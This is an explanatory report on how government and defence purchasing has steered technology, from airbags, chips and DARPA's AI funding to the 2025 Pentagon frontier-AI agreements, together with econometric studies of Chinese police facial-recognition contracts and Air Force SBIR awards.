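# Defense and government procurement as an influence on frontier AI capabilities

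## How a government purchase can change what developers build

In 2025 the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four frontier developers that train some of the most capable AI models in existence. These companies also sell their models to businesses and the public, so the department is one customer among many, and it is an open question how far it can change what they build. The direction of any change also matters, because a military buyer might push developers towards skills that make software safer for everyone, such as repairing flaws, or towards intelligence work, breaking into computer systems and weapons.

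### One purchase

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" by July 2026 for both warfighting and "enterprise" purposes, which roughly means office work (U.S. Department of Defense, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, 2025). The agreement was worth $200 million, of which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 that day.

The larger figure is a contract ceiling, which limits what the buyer may spend but does not commit it to spending anything. The smaller is an obligation, which the *Federal Spending Guide*, the handbook to the government's public spending data, defines as a promise to spend funds. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal contract records, still showed about $2.0 million committed to OpenAI, although the end date had moved to June 2027. That amount matches the other record, but HigherGov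 listed the award's maximum as $1,999,999 rather than $200 million.

The buyer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread the use of data and AI through the armed forces. A month later, CDAO (2025) named all four developers, each with a $200 million ceiling, and described its approach as "commercial-first", meaning that it looks for products already on the market and adapts them to military work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead funds research for the Pentagon, often on technology that nobody sells yet.

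CDAO used an other transaction agreement, a contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, recounts complaints from companies that rarely sell to the military about slow awards, intellectual property disputes and having to set up an accounting system that only the government demands. Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides can instead negotiate their terms from scratch. Two other features affect what a developer builds. A "prototype" can simply be a new military application of a commercial product, so a company can deliver one without inventing anything. And if the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award the follow-on production work without a new competition, which makes a small first award worth more than its face value.

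The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) points out that the exemptions also remove rules Congress wrote to promote transparency and competition. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the Pentagon asked a developer to change. In its announcement, OpenAI listed health care for service members, data on military programs and "proactive cyber defense", and said every use had to fit its usage policies, which are its rules on what customers may do with a model. But a customer can find new uses for a product without altering it, so new uses alone don't show steering. Steering is a change in what a developer builds that would not have happened without the buyer.

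### Five channels

The simplest way for a government to change what a company builds is to pay for the change. In the early 1980s, few American cars had airbags. NHTSA, the government's road safety agency, paid to fit them in 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans for federal employees. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1985) said she hoped the program would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted them.

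A buyer can instead specify what it will accept. In *Executive Order 12845* (1993), President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard for low power use. He reasoned in the preamble, printed in the Federal Register (1993), that the government bought more computer equipment than anyone else in the world and could therefore speed up the whole market. A written specification costs the buyer little, but suppliers comply most readily with specifications that require the least change. The trade press spotted this weakness at once. According to *Energy Star PCs Debut* (1993), the environmental agency behind the label could have set a tough limit and risked having no manufacturer take part, but it chose a lenient one that took little effort to meet.

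A government can offer developers experience with their products in use. The US government's airbag fleets, which included police cars retrofitted with airbags and 300 Tempos for the Pentagon, covered an estimated 315 million miles. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles* (Roberts, 1989) reported that the bags had gone off in 167 crashes by March 1989. They had also gone off without a collision in one police car and one Tempo, and engineers changed both designs as a result. No manufacturer could have found those faults without cars on the road. For AI companies, the equivalent is access to users, which helps explain why OpenAI agreed in August 2025 to offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each (General Services Administration, 2025).

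Suppliers design their products to pass the buyer's tests. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) required passenger cars for federal use to meet safety standards, so a carmaker that failed them lost sales to the federal fleet. Tests have this effect only if someone runs them, and experimental and research contracts may not require testing or a risk assessment. Khlaaf, a critic of the 2025 awards, objected in comments on the AI Now Institute's site that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems.

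The last channel is exclusion. If a property manager stops calling a plumber because he refuses weekend jobs, she gets no weekend work from him, but every other plumber in town learns that refusing can lose them business. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that the week ended with the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's government contracts and a new agreement for OpenAI. Exclusion can change the behaviour of the excluded supplier's rivals, so an observer has to watch them too.

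### The developer's choice

All five channels act on one decision. A developer that thinks only of money adapts its model to a government request when

R + S > C + L

R is the extra revenue from the government. It counts only what the developer gains by adapting, not what the government would have paid for the standard product. S is the value of useful spillovers, such as a feature that banks will also pay for. C is the cost of adapting, including the engineers and computing power that the company takes away from other work. L is the commercial revenue lost, for instance because other customers dislike the change. (Strictly, R and L should be profits, since serving a customer also costs money.)

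In this example, where all numbers are invented, a developer has $10 billion a year in commercial sales and a government buyer offers it $20 million for a change. The offer equals 0.2% of the developer's annual commercial sales, so the developer might be expected to ignore it. The table shows three changes the buyer could request, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Request | Spillovers (S) | Cost (C) | Lost sales (L) | Net cost (C + L − S) | What the developer does |
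|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tamper-proof log of every answer | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | Builds it for the buyer |
| Looser limits on military use in the model everyone buys | 10 | 40 | 100 | 130 | Declines |
| Better repair of software flaws | 60 | 30 | 0 | −30 | Builds it anyway |

The calculation depends on L, the part of the commercial business that the change puts at risk, and not on the full $10 billion. L is zero for the log, and a buyer offering $4 million would have got it too. A small buyer can therefore get a cheap change from a very large company, but it will struggle to get one that offends even one commercial customer in a hundred. The developer can get around that problem by building a separate government version, which raises C but lowers L.

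In the third row, the government asks for better flaw repair, gets it, and may well announce a success, but the developer would have done the work without federal money. A purchase changes what a developer builds only when the net cost is above zero and below R. If the net cost is below zero, the developer would do the work anyway, and if it is above R, the government gets nothing.

R is partly a guess about the future. If OpenAI had put its chance of collecting the full $200 million at one in ten (another invented number), the award's expected value would have been about $20 million, ten times the sum committed. So a developer may adapt for a contract that commits little money, and may stop adapting once it no longer sees a realistic chance of collecting the maximum.

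The inequality has failed in practice in car buying. Congress asked for safer federal cars in 1964 but also capped the price of a sedan at $1,500, and by 1968 the government was short of bids and considering a switch to compacts, according to Walberg (1968). Although the government bought about 50,000 vehicles a year, it bought no airbag cars for the 1986 model year because it could not agree on a price with Ford, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported.

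### Demand-pull innovation and its critics

Demand-pull innovation is the theory that customer demand leads to new technology. *Pushes and Pulls* (Godin and Lane, 2013) traces it to researchers in the 1960s who had started to study innovation from the buyer's side rather than the laboratory's. In its strong form, the theory holds that market demand, not scientific discovery, drives innovation. If that is correct, a government that wants safer AI could get it by placing orders for it.

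In the best-known criticism, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, the economists Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) re-examined the empirical studies that supported the theory and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that the studies used the word "demand" too loosely. Economists use it to mean what buyers will purchase at a given price, but the studies applied it to so many influences that almost any successful invention could count as a response to demand, since someone had presumably needed it. The studies also addressed different questions about different kinds of innovation, so their results did not support a single finding. According to a user-written summary on AcaWiki, Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that some studies had picked their cases by outcome and that some had measured how inventions spread rather than how they arose. They held that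 both demand and supply are crucial.

Most of this carries over to military AI. If a general says the armed forces need a model that never invents facts, that need becomes demand only when the Pentagon will pay a price a developer will accept. Supply also sets limits, because no order from any buyer in 2010 could have produced a chatbot that repairs software. The distinction between spreading and inventing is perhaps the most useful part. An office that buys "commercial-first" is designed to help existing products spread, so it can be expected to cause adaptations more often than inventions. DARPA works on the supply side, so evidence that it created a technology is not evidence that CDAO's purchases do. Collecting only the cases in which the government asked for something and got it repeats the error of picking cases by outcome, so the sample should also include orders that failed.

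### Why the order of arrival matters

A government purchase can matter a good deal even if it only brings a capability forward by two years. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The reasoning is that many technologies will arrive eventually whatever any one actor does, but that their order is easier to influence. A world that learns to make vaccines in weeks before it learns to design viruses faces less danger than one that learns these in the opposite order.

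The argument assumes that someone has enough influence to change the order in which technologies are developed. Government purchasing might provide that influence, but only within the limits of the inequality. The argument also assumes that someone can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, which is often hard with software.

Finding software flaws is the clearest example. A flaw is an error in a program that may let an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. A model searches code for flaws in much the same way for a defender as for an attacker. The defender then has to write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it installed on every machine that runs the program, while the attacker has to turn the flaw into a working break-in but may need only one unrepaired machine. But defenders usually have the full source code and can search it before release,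 when there are no users to attack. So the same gain in skill could favour either side, depending on who gets it first and how fast repairs are installed.

Whether the Pentagon's spending on better flaw-finding made anyone safer depends on what it rewarded. Developers had a reason to improve at defence, the slower half of the job, if it paid for working repairs, and at attack if it paid for break-ins. Making models more predictable also has mixed effects, since a model that reliably follows instructions is safer to rely on but also makes a better component for a weapon.

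### What would the developer have built anyway?

To judge whether a buyer caused a change, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the buyer. The second can't be observed, so it has to be inferred from indirect evidence, as the airbag cars illustrate. The government ordered airbags, Ford supplied them, and airbags later became ordinary equipment. But in July 1984, seven months before her speech at the delivery of the Tempos, Dole had signed an order requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Ford would therefore have had to install one or the other even if the government had bought no cars.

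In March 1986, after the federal order had ended, Ford was still selling airbags as an option, and no other American manufacturer was. Ford's lead suggests that the 1985 order led it to offer the option sooner, though Ford may have bid because it was already ahead. Regulation did more to spread airbags to every car later. The redesign after the two accidental deployments is the change most plausibly due to the fleets, because the faults came to light there.

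The same clues can help show what an AI developer would have built without a government purchase. They include whether the developer already offered the feature to commercial customers before the contract, whether rivals without a contract built it at about the same time, and whether it disappeared when the buyer left. If OpenAI's models became better at cyber defense on the same schedule as those of competitors with no Pentagon money, the Pentagon bought that skill but did not cause it. The case for steering is much stronger if OpenAI built something for the Pentagon that no other customer had wanted enough to pay for.

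## Cold War and DARPA funding of computing and AI

The US government paid for so much of early American computing that its influence on the field should be easy to find. It bought components in bulk, commissioned whole systems, funded laboratories with few conditions, offered prizes and sometimes withdrew funding. Some of this changed what companies and researchers built, but some of the money went to dead ends or to work that others were already doing.

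### Chips for missiles and the Moon

An integrated circuit is a set of transistors (electronic switches) and their connections, made together on one chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working one in 1958. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first products were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the chip industry (Slomovic 1988), reports that IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

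Two government decisions created the market for integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $4–6 million in all. By 1965 the Minuteman program was the larger customer. Electronics World (1965) reported that its contractor bought $16 million worth of circuits that year, about a fifth of all American sales.

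The sales figures below are Slomovic's, taken largely from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), which is also the source of the average prices.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
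| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The early shares are estimates, and other estimates are lower. Electronics World put the military at about 65% of 1964 sales, though that figure may exclude NASA. The government was by far the largest customer on any of these figures.

Chip makers' costs fell by 20 to 30% each time their cumulative output doubled, according to the economist David Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. The table is roughly consistent with this. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 244 million in total by the end of 1968, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. The price fell from $50 to $2.33 over that period, or 23% per doubling. Seven of the doublings had happened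 by the end of 1965, when the government had spent only $111 million. Output doubles quickly when it starts near zero, so an early buyer can bring the price down a long way with far less money than a later buyer would need.

Military demand also changed what transistors were made of. Germanium was easier to work with, and in 1957 a germanium transistor cost $1.85 on average, against $17.81 for a silicon one, according to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999). But silicon worked over a wider range of temperatures, which missiles needed. By 1965 a silicon transistor cost 86 cents. Japanese and European companies, which sold mainly to makers of consumer goods, concentrated on germanium in the early years, and Langlois and Steinmueller think American companies would have developed in a similar direction without military revenue. Silicon would probably have replaced germanium eventually, since it was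 also better for fast digital computers, but military demand made American companies good at it sooner.

The armed forces did much worse when they tried to choose the technology themselves, because sponsoring research meant guessing which approach would work instead of waiting to buy one that did. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", and the Navy and Air Force backed other ways of shrinking electronics. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programs. Kilby worked without government funding, although he knew the government was interested. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. In 1959 established companies, mostly makers of the older vacuum tubes, received 78% of the government's semiconductor research money, while newer companies made 63% of sales.

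### How Apollo bought reliability

Chips in a spacecraft's guidance computer need to be more reliable than those in a radio, because a failure could kill the crew. Eldon Hall's team at MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, found that testing a small sample from each delivery couldn't guarantee a low enough failure rate. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) describes the approach they used instead.

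The computer's designers built all its logic from one simple circuit, the three-input NOR gate, whose output is on only when all three inputs are off. This took a few more circuits than a mixed design would have, but it let them order huge numbers of an identical part from several competing manufacturers and see enough failures to learn from them. They tested every circuit nondestructively, tested samples to destruction, and examined each failed part to find the cause.

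The team judged deliveries by the kind of fault as well as the number. It could tolerate some faults that testing reliably caught, but might reject a whole delivery over one that could stay hidden for months. During the early purchases, the team told suppliers what had failed and why, and the suppliers tried to correct their processes. According to a summary kept by the NASA Office of Logic Design, the threat of rejection gave suppliers a reason to remove the causes of failure.

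By mid-1964 the circuits in Apollo computers had run for a combined 19 million hours with two failures. Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, cited Apollo as proof that integrated circuits were reliable. The same article contained the prediction now called Moore's law. Commercial customers therefore benefited from tests they hadn't paid for. Apollo's engineers could be much stricter than the officials behind Energy Star because the chip makers had almost no other customers.

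The government lost that leverage as commercial demand grew rapidly, and by the mid-1970s it was buying only about a tenth of American semiconductors. Around 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program to get advanced chips for weapons. The program's budget grew from about $200 million to nearly $900 million, but Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives because commercial products had come to dominate the market. Slomovic, writing before the program ended, reported that it had met its first technical targets, though the armed forces were slow to use the chips and companies outside the program were developing similar ones anyway. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices had stayed out partly because they feared secrecy rules would restrict their commercial sales.

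### SAGE and the first commercial computers

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an Air Force network built to combine radar reports and help direct fighters towards attacking Soviet bombers. Its computers had to respond immediately, run day and night and show their results on screens, whereas businesses in the 1950s mostly wanted machines to process records such as payroll overnight.

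IBM supplied more than fifty large computers for SAGE, and Air Force contracts brought in over half of its computer revenue during the decade. Through this work, IBM learned to manufacture magnetic-core memory in quantity, and it later drew on the experience to build an airline reservation system with American Airlines. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits SAGE with giving early mainframes a significant boost. SAGE was less successful as a defence, because by the time the network was complete in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had missiles that SAGE could not stop.

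Smaller government orders could matter too. IBM was unsure whether to put its 650 computer into full-scale development, and Mowery reports that 50 expected government sales, out of a forecast 250, influenced its decision to go ahead. Those expected orders helped to close the gap between what the machine cost to develop and what IBM expected businesses to pay. IBM eventually sold 1,800 of the machines.

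### Licklider's open-ended grants

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on SAGE, joined DARPA (called ARPA until 1972) in October 1962 to run what became its Information Processing Techniques Office. DARPA wanted research on command and control, meaning how commanders get information and give orders. Licklider argued that commanders, like scientists, needed a computer that answered while they were still thinking about the problem. He had proposed this in a 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", before he had any military budget to spend.

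J. C. R. Licklider gave large DARPA grants to a few groups he trusted. One grant paid for Project MAC at MIT, which developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. The same grant supported Marvin Minsky's AI group. DARPA also funded John McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford and the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. These researchers largely chose their own problems, including chess, mathematical proofs and robot arms that stacked blocks.

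Few other sponsors would have paid for AI research on that scale, so DARPA strongly influenced how large the field became and which universities led it, but it had much less effect on which problems they worked on. It steered the field by choosing which people to fund, which suited a time when nobody could yet write a useful specification for the work.

### Cuts and conditions

A dominant sponsor can shrink a field quickly, as happened with machine translation. American intelligence agencies and the armed forces wanted to read Soviet science, and the government spent about $20 million on translation research in the decade after a promising 1954 demonstration. It then appointed a committee, ALPAC, to review the results. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, ALPAC found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also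 found no shortage of human translators, so the agencies needed machine translation less than they had supposed.

Funding for machine translation collapsed, and most American groups left the field for a decade or more. Yet in 1970 the Air Force began using Systran, a commercial system, to translate Russian documents. Its output was rough but good enough for analysts to decide which papers needed a proper translation. ALPAC had also recommended funding basic research on language, but sponsors were much less eager to do that than to make cuts.

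Congress intervened more broadly in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording the next year, so the amendment may have affected research funding less than the conditions that led to it. Budgets were tight, and the Vietnam War was making universities wary of military money.

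DARPA's managers asked for clearer results in the 1970s. A speech program that began in 1971 aimed to produce a system that could understand connected speech using a 1,000-word vocabulary, with errors in fewer than a tenth of sentences. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met that target in 1976, but it was not useful because it ran far slower than people speak and accepted only a narrow set of sentences. DARPA did not fund the next stage the researchers wanted.

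### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over ten years trying to advance the whole field of machine intelligence at once (Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Japan had announced its own plan for intelligent computers, and fear of falling behind helped persuade Congress to fund the program.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted military applications that would spur advances in the technology and show Congress what it was funding. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, cared more about developing the underlying technology. The plan tried to do both by promising the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for fighter pilots and the Navy a battle management system, all of which would depend on new chips, faster computers and better AI.

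In 1985 the vehicle followed a paved test road at about walking pace. It later went faster, but shadows and changes in the light caused errors in its vision system, and DARPA gave up on it as a military demonstration before the decade ended. Military demand for a robot scout was not enough to make computer vision work. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved machine intelligence, although it produced advances in computer hardware and several other areas. DARPA did not manage to integrate the program's separate technologies.

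DARPA helped the company Thinking Machines develop the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors working in parallel, and helped laboratories buy it. This support was effective in steering computer development while it lasted, because few businesses wanted such a machine. But commercial demand remained too low to sustain the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 1994 as defence budgets shrank.

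### A desert race and a digital assistant

Twenty years after Strategic Computing began, DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a prize competition, the Grand Challenge. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed fastest over a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 the best entry covered just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, with Stanford's finishing first.

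DARPA did not have to pick a method in advance, and teams raised much of their own funding. Research on self-driving cars predated the race. A German group led by Ernst Dickmanns had driven a largely automated car from Munich to Denmark in 1995. The race brought many teams to the same problem at once and showed the public how much they had improved in eighteen months. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. The military missed its 2015 goal by a wide margin. DARPA has since used the prize format again, including for automated software repair in its AI Cyber Challenge.

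CALO was a conventional research contract that ran from 2003 to 2008. DARPA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to lead a group of universities and companies in building an office assistant that learned from its user. The wider program cost about $150 million. The Army adopted some of the software for its command posts. SRI also set up a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Apple put the company's assistant into the iPhone the following year.

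Siri was only partly a product of military funding. Adam Cheyer, one of its founders, had been a leader of DARPA's CALO project, which gave SRI years of experience with assistants. But Siri's founders designed a different product, which matched spoken requests to services such as restaurant booking. DARPA had not asked for a telephone assistant, and Google was working on voice search without a CALO contract. CALO probably explains why Siri came out of SRI, but it is weaker evidence that phones would not have had assistants without the project.

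### Did military money set the direction of AI?

*The Closed World* (1996), by the historian Paul Edwards, is the best-known argument that the military shaped computing. Edwards argues that the Cold War ambition to watch and control events across the globe from a central command shaped both computers and the idea of the mind as a machine that processes information. He describes influence in both directions, which he calls "mutual orientation", with engineers teaching officers what computers could do and officers giving engineers new problems to solve.

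His main example is Whirlwind, the MIT computer that led to SAGE. It began as a flight simulator for the Navy, but Jay Forrester's team became more interested in building a general-purpose digital computer. When the Navy lost patience with the cost, air defence gave the team a new justification and a richer sponsor. This suggests the researchers were pursuing their own aims. But the new sponsor needed a machine that could track aircraft as they moved, and it paid to make Whirlwind the basis for a continental network of such machines.

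Edwards's argument fits the record of Licklider's office less well. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, in *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), show that the office's managers came from the research community and shared many of its goals. Researchers could describe almost any advance in computing as useful for command and control. An officer would have been unlikely to request block-stacking robots or chess programs first.

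British AI offers a rough comparison. Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh relied mainly on civilian money, yet it also worked on games and built a robot that assembled toys from wooden parts. Edinburgh researchers read the American work, so the two programs weren't independent, but the similarity suggests that military money did not determine which problems AI researchers found interesting. It had a larger effect on the size of the field, on which laboratories prospered and on the development of interactive computing. British AI also lost much of its civilian funding after a critical government review in 1973, so depending on a single sponsor was dangerous whether the sponsor was military or civilian.

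### When steering worked

The government's share of the market explains much of its influence over suppliers. It steered chip makers when it bought most of their integrated circuits, but struggled to do so when it bought only a tenth of their semiconductors. There is no fixed threshold, however. A fifth of expected sales can be enough if the company is undecided, as with the IBM 650. Influence depends on the buyer's share of the business at stake in a particular decision. Today the government supplies only a small part of frontier AI developers' revenue, which resembles the chip market of 1980 more than that of 1962, but it could still dominate a niche such as software with mathematical proofs of correctness.

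Even the only buyer in a market can't get something nobody knows how to make. Government agencies dominated the funding of American machine translation but did not get good translations. Minuteman and Apollo succeeded partly because the integrated circuit already existed, so the government was paying manufacturers to improve a working device.

The buyer also had to be able to tell whether a project had succeeded. Apollo's engineers could measure a failure rate and trace each fault to its cause, and it was easy to see whether a truck had crossed the desert. Harpy's target was just as clear but left out much of what a user would need. This condition is probably the hardest to meet for AI models, because a developer can train a model to pass a test of predictable behaviour without making it predictable elsewhere.

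Finally, the changes that lasted were those other customers came to want. Chip makers kept using silicon after the government became a minor customer because computer companies needed it too, whereas the Connection Machine had no comparable market outside the government.

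## Measured effects of Chinese police contracts and US Air Force awards

The history of early computing can only suggest what suppliers would have done without government demand, because we can't observe what IBM would have decided about the 650 if it hadn't expected government orders. Economists have found stronger evidence by comparing many firms that won government work with similar firms that lost, or that won a different kind of contract. They have studied Chinese facial-recognition companies and small American businesses that applied for Air Force money.

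### Police video and shop software

Facial-recognition software improves as it trains on more pictures of faces, ideally with many of the same person from different angles. Chinese police forces collect huge numbers of these pictures from street cameras, and the companies that process the video for them gain access to it. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether such companies later produced more software for ordinary businesses, such as programs that track shoppers around a store.

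Government contracts could have either reduced or increased firms' commercial work. Engineers building a police system have less time to build one for shops, but the same video, or an algorithm trained on it, can be used for both.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms have to register new software with a ministry, and the team used these registrations to count each firm's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand as commercial, governmental or general, and trained a neural network to sort the rest.

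The team looked only at firms whose first government contract came from the police or another public security agency. It split them by the number of surveillance cameras per resident in the prefecture (an administrative area below the province) that awarded the contract. Of these firms, 387 had "data-rich" contracts, from prefectures above the median, and 532 had "data-scarce" ones. The team then compared how much each group's output had grown since before the contract. Comparing firms with and without police contracts would have been misleading, because police forces choose capable suppliers and a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data.

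After three years, the data-rich contracts had led to about 1.9 more commercial products per firm than the data-scarce ones (95% interval 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% over the pre-contract level. For government software the gap was 2.9 products (1.7 to 4.2), or 52%. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released more commercial software afterwards, so the gap was not caused by a decline in their output. The commercial gap didn't widen steadily, falling from about 1.0 products after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months.

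Firms bid less for data-rich contracts, and more firms competed for them, as one would expect if they valued the video as well as the money. In terms of the developer's choice, a large spillover (S) makes up for lower government revenue (R).

The main weakness is that nobody observed how much video a firm received or what it was allowed to keep, so Beraja and colleagues used the number of cameras as a proxy for both. Prefectures with many cameras may also be richer or better connected. The result held when they adjusted for local income and contract size, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai and firms that had won contracts in their home province. The two groups' trends also did not differ significantly in the two years before their contracts. But the police did not award contracts at random, and firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already released more software.

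Classification errors could also explain part of the gap. In tests, the neural network identified a product's intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Firms with data-rich contracts made more government software, and the network could have labeled some of it as commercial. The team got much the same result when it counted only products that the network had classified with greater confidence, which makes this explanation less likely.

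Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of more data rather than less among firms that all had contracts, not what those firms would have built without a police customer. It also counts products without measuring their quality or sales.

### When unrest drives the purchase

A buyer with a political purpose might pull companies away from what other customers want. In *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of the police-data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that surveillance states' demand for AI could distort innovation even if it promoted growth. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for such a distortion in *AI-tocracy*, using the same firms and contract records.

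The team added data on 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the numbers normally vary), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.28. Something else, such as a local boom, could have caused both increases, so the team made a second estimate using only the unrest it could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. This effect was larger, at 0.38 (0.21 to 0.54).

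The technology also seems to have helped the police limit unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had bought one standard deviation more of the technology. That estimate is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis and somewhat more significant with more controls. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no significant effect on unrest.

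The companies also benefited. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. This estimate is much larger than the earlier study's 1.9 products because it includes everything a contract brings, such as money and contacts, and not just the benefit of richer data. The comparison is also less strict, since it relies mainly on how firms changed after winning. As a check, the team compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same prefectures, and the police contracts still led to more software.

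Firms produced more government and commercial software, and the commercial gain was no smaller than after police contracts in calm places. The chance that a firm would start exporting tripled, although the team found only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI.

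The two Chinese studies agree, but they are not independent. They count software from the same registry and sort it with the same kind of neural network, so an error in the registry or the sorting would affect both studies.

### Just above and just below the line

US Air Force awards allow a cleaner comparison because the Air Force ranks applicants by score. Its Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program gives a firm a small award to study an idea, after which the firm can apply for a larger one to build a prototype. The Air Force traditionally invited proposals on highly specific topics, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open topics, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

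Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two approaches. In both, evaluators score each proposal independently on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The program adds up the scores and funds proposals from the top until the money runs out. If there is money for ten awards, the firms in tenth and eleventh place may be almost equally good, but only one wins. If firms just above the cutoff consistently do much better afterwards than firms just below it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

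The comparison between firms just above and just below the line would be invalid if evaluators could push favoured firms over it. That would leave unusually many firms just above the line, but the team found no such cluster. Firms on either side also had similar histories of patents, investment and military contracts.

The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The study followed them until January 2023. The main estimates use all of these firms but give more weight to those near the award cutoff. In the table, effects are in percentage points, and the intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

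| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning a specified topic | Effect of winning an open topic | Open minus specified (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 (1 to 39) |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 (1 to 24) |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 (4 to 31) |
| Patent drawing on unusually varied fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 (3 to 14) |
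| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 (−20 to 0) |

Winning an open topic improved a firm's chances on the first four measures, but winning a specified topic had no reliable positive effect on any of them. The clearest effect of winning a specified topic was more SBIR awards. Pentagon officials were already worried about "SBIR mills", firms that depend on repeated research awards and never sell a product.

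*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the team's summary for Microeconomic Insights, calls the evidence "compelling". It is compelling for the direction of the difference, but less so for its size. The interval for Pentagon contracts runs from almost zero to 39 points, and much of the 20-point gap comes from the negative estimate for specified topics, which could easily be due to chance. When the team included every proposal since 2003, the gap fell to 9 points (1 to 18). The main sample also contains only six open competitions, against 328 specified ones, so anything unusual about those six could affect the results.

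An open award was worth about $50,000 and a specified one $150,000, so the size of the award does not explain the advantage of open topics. Howell and colleagues think a winning company could show investors that a large military customer was interested, which made the company worth investing in for the chance of a much bigger contract.

Open topics might also have done better because they attracted better firms. About 10% of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% for specified topics. Among 507 firms that had applied for specified topics before trying an open one, winning an open topic still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by 16 percentage points (3 to 30). The effect on venture capital was 6 points and not clearly different from zero, so differences between applicants probably explain part of open topics' advantage in raising venture capital.

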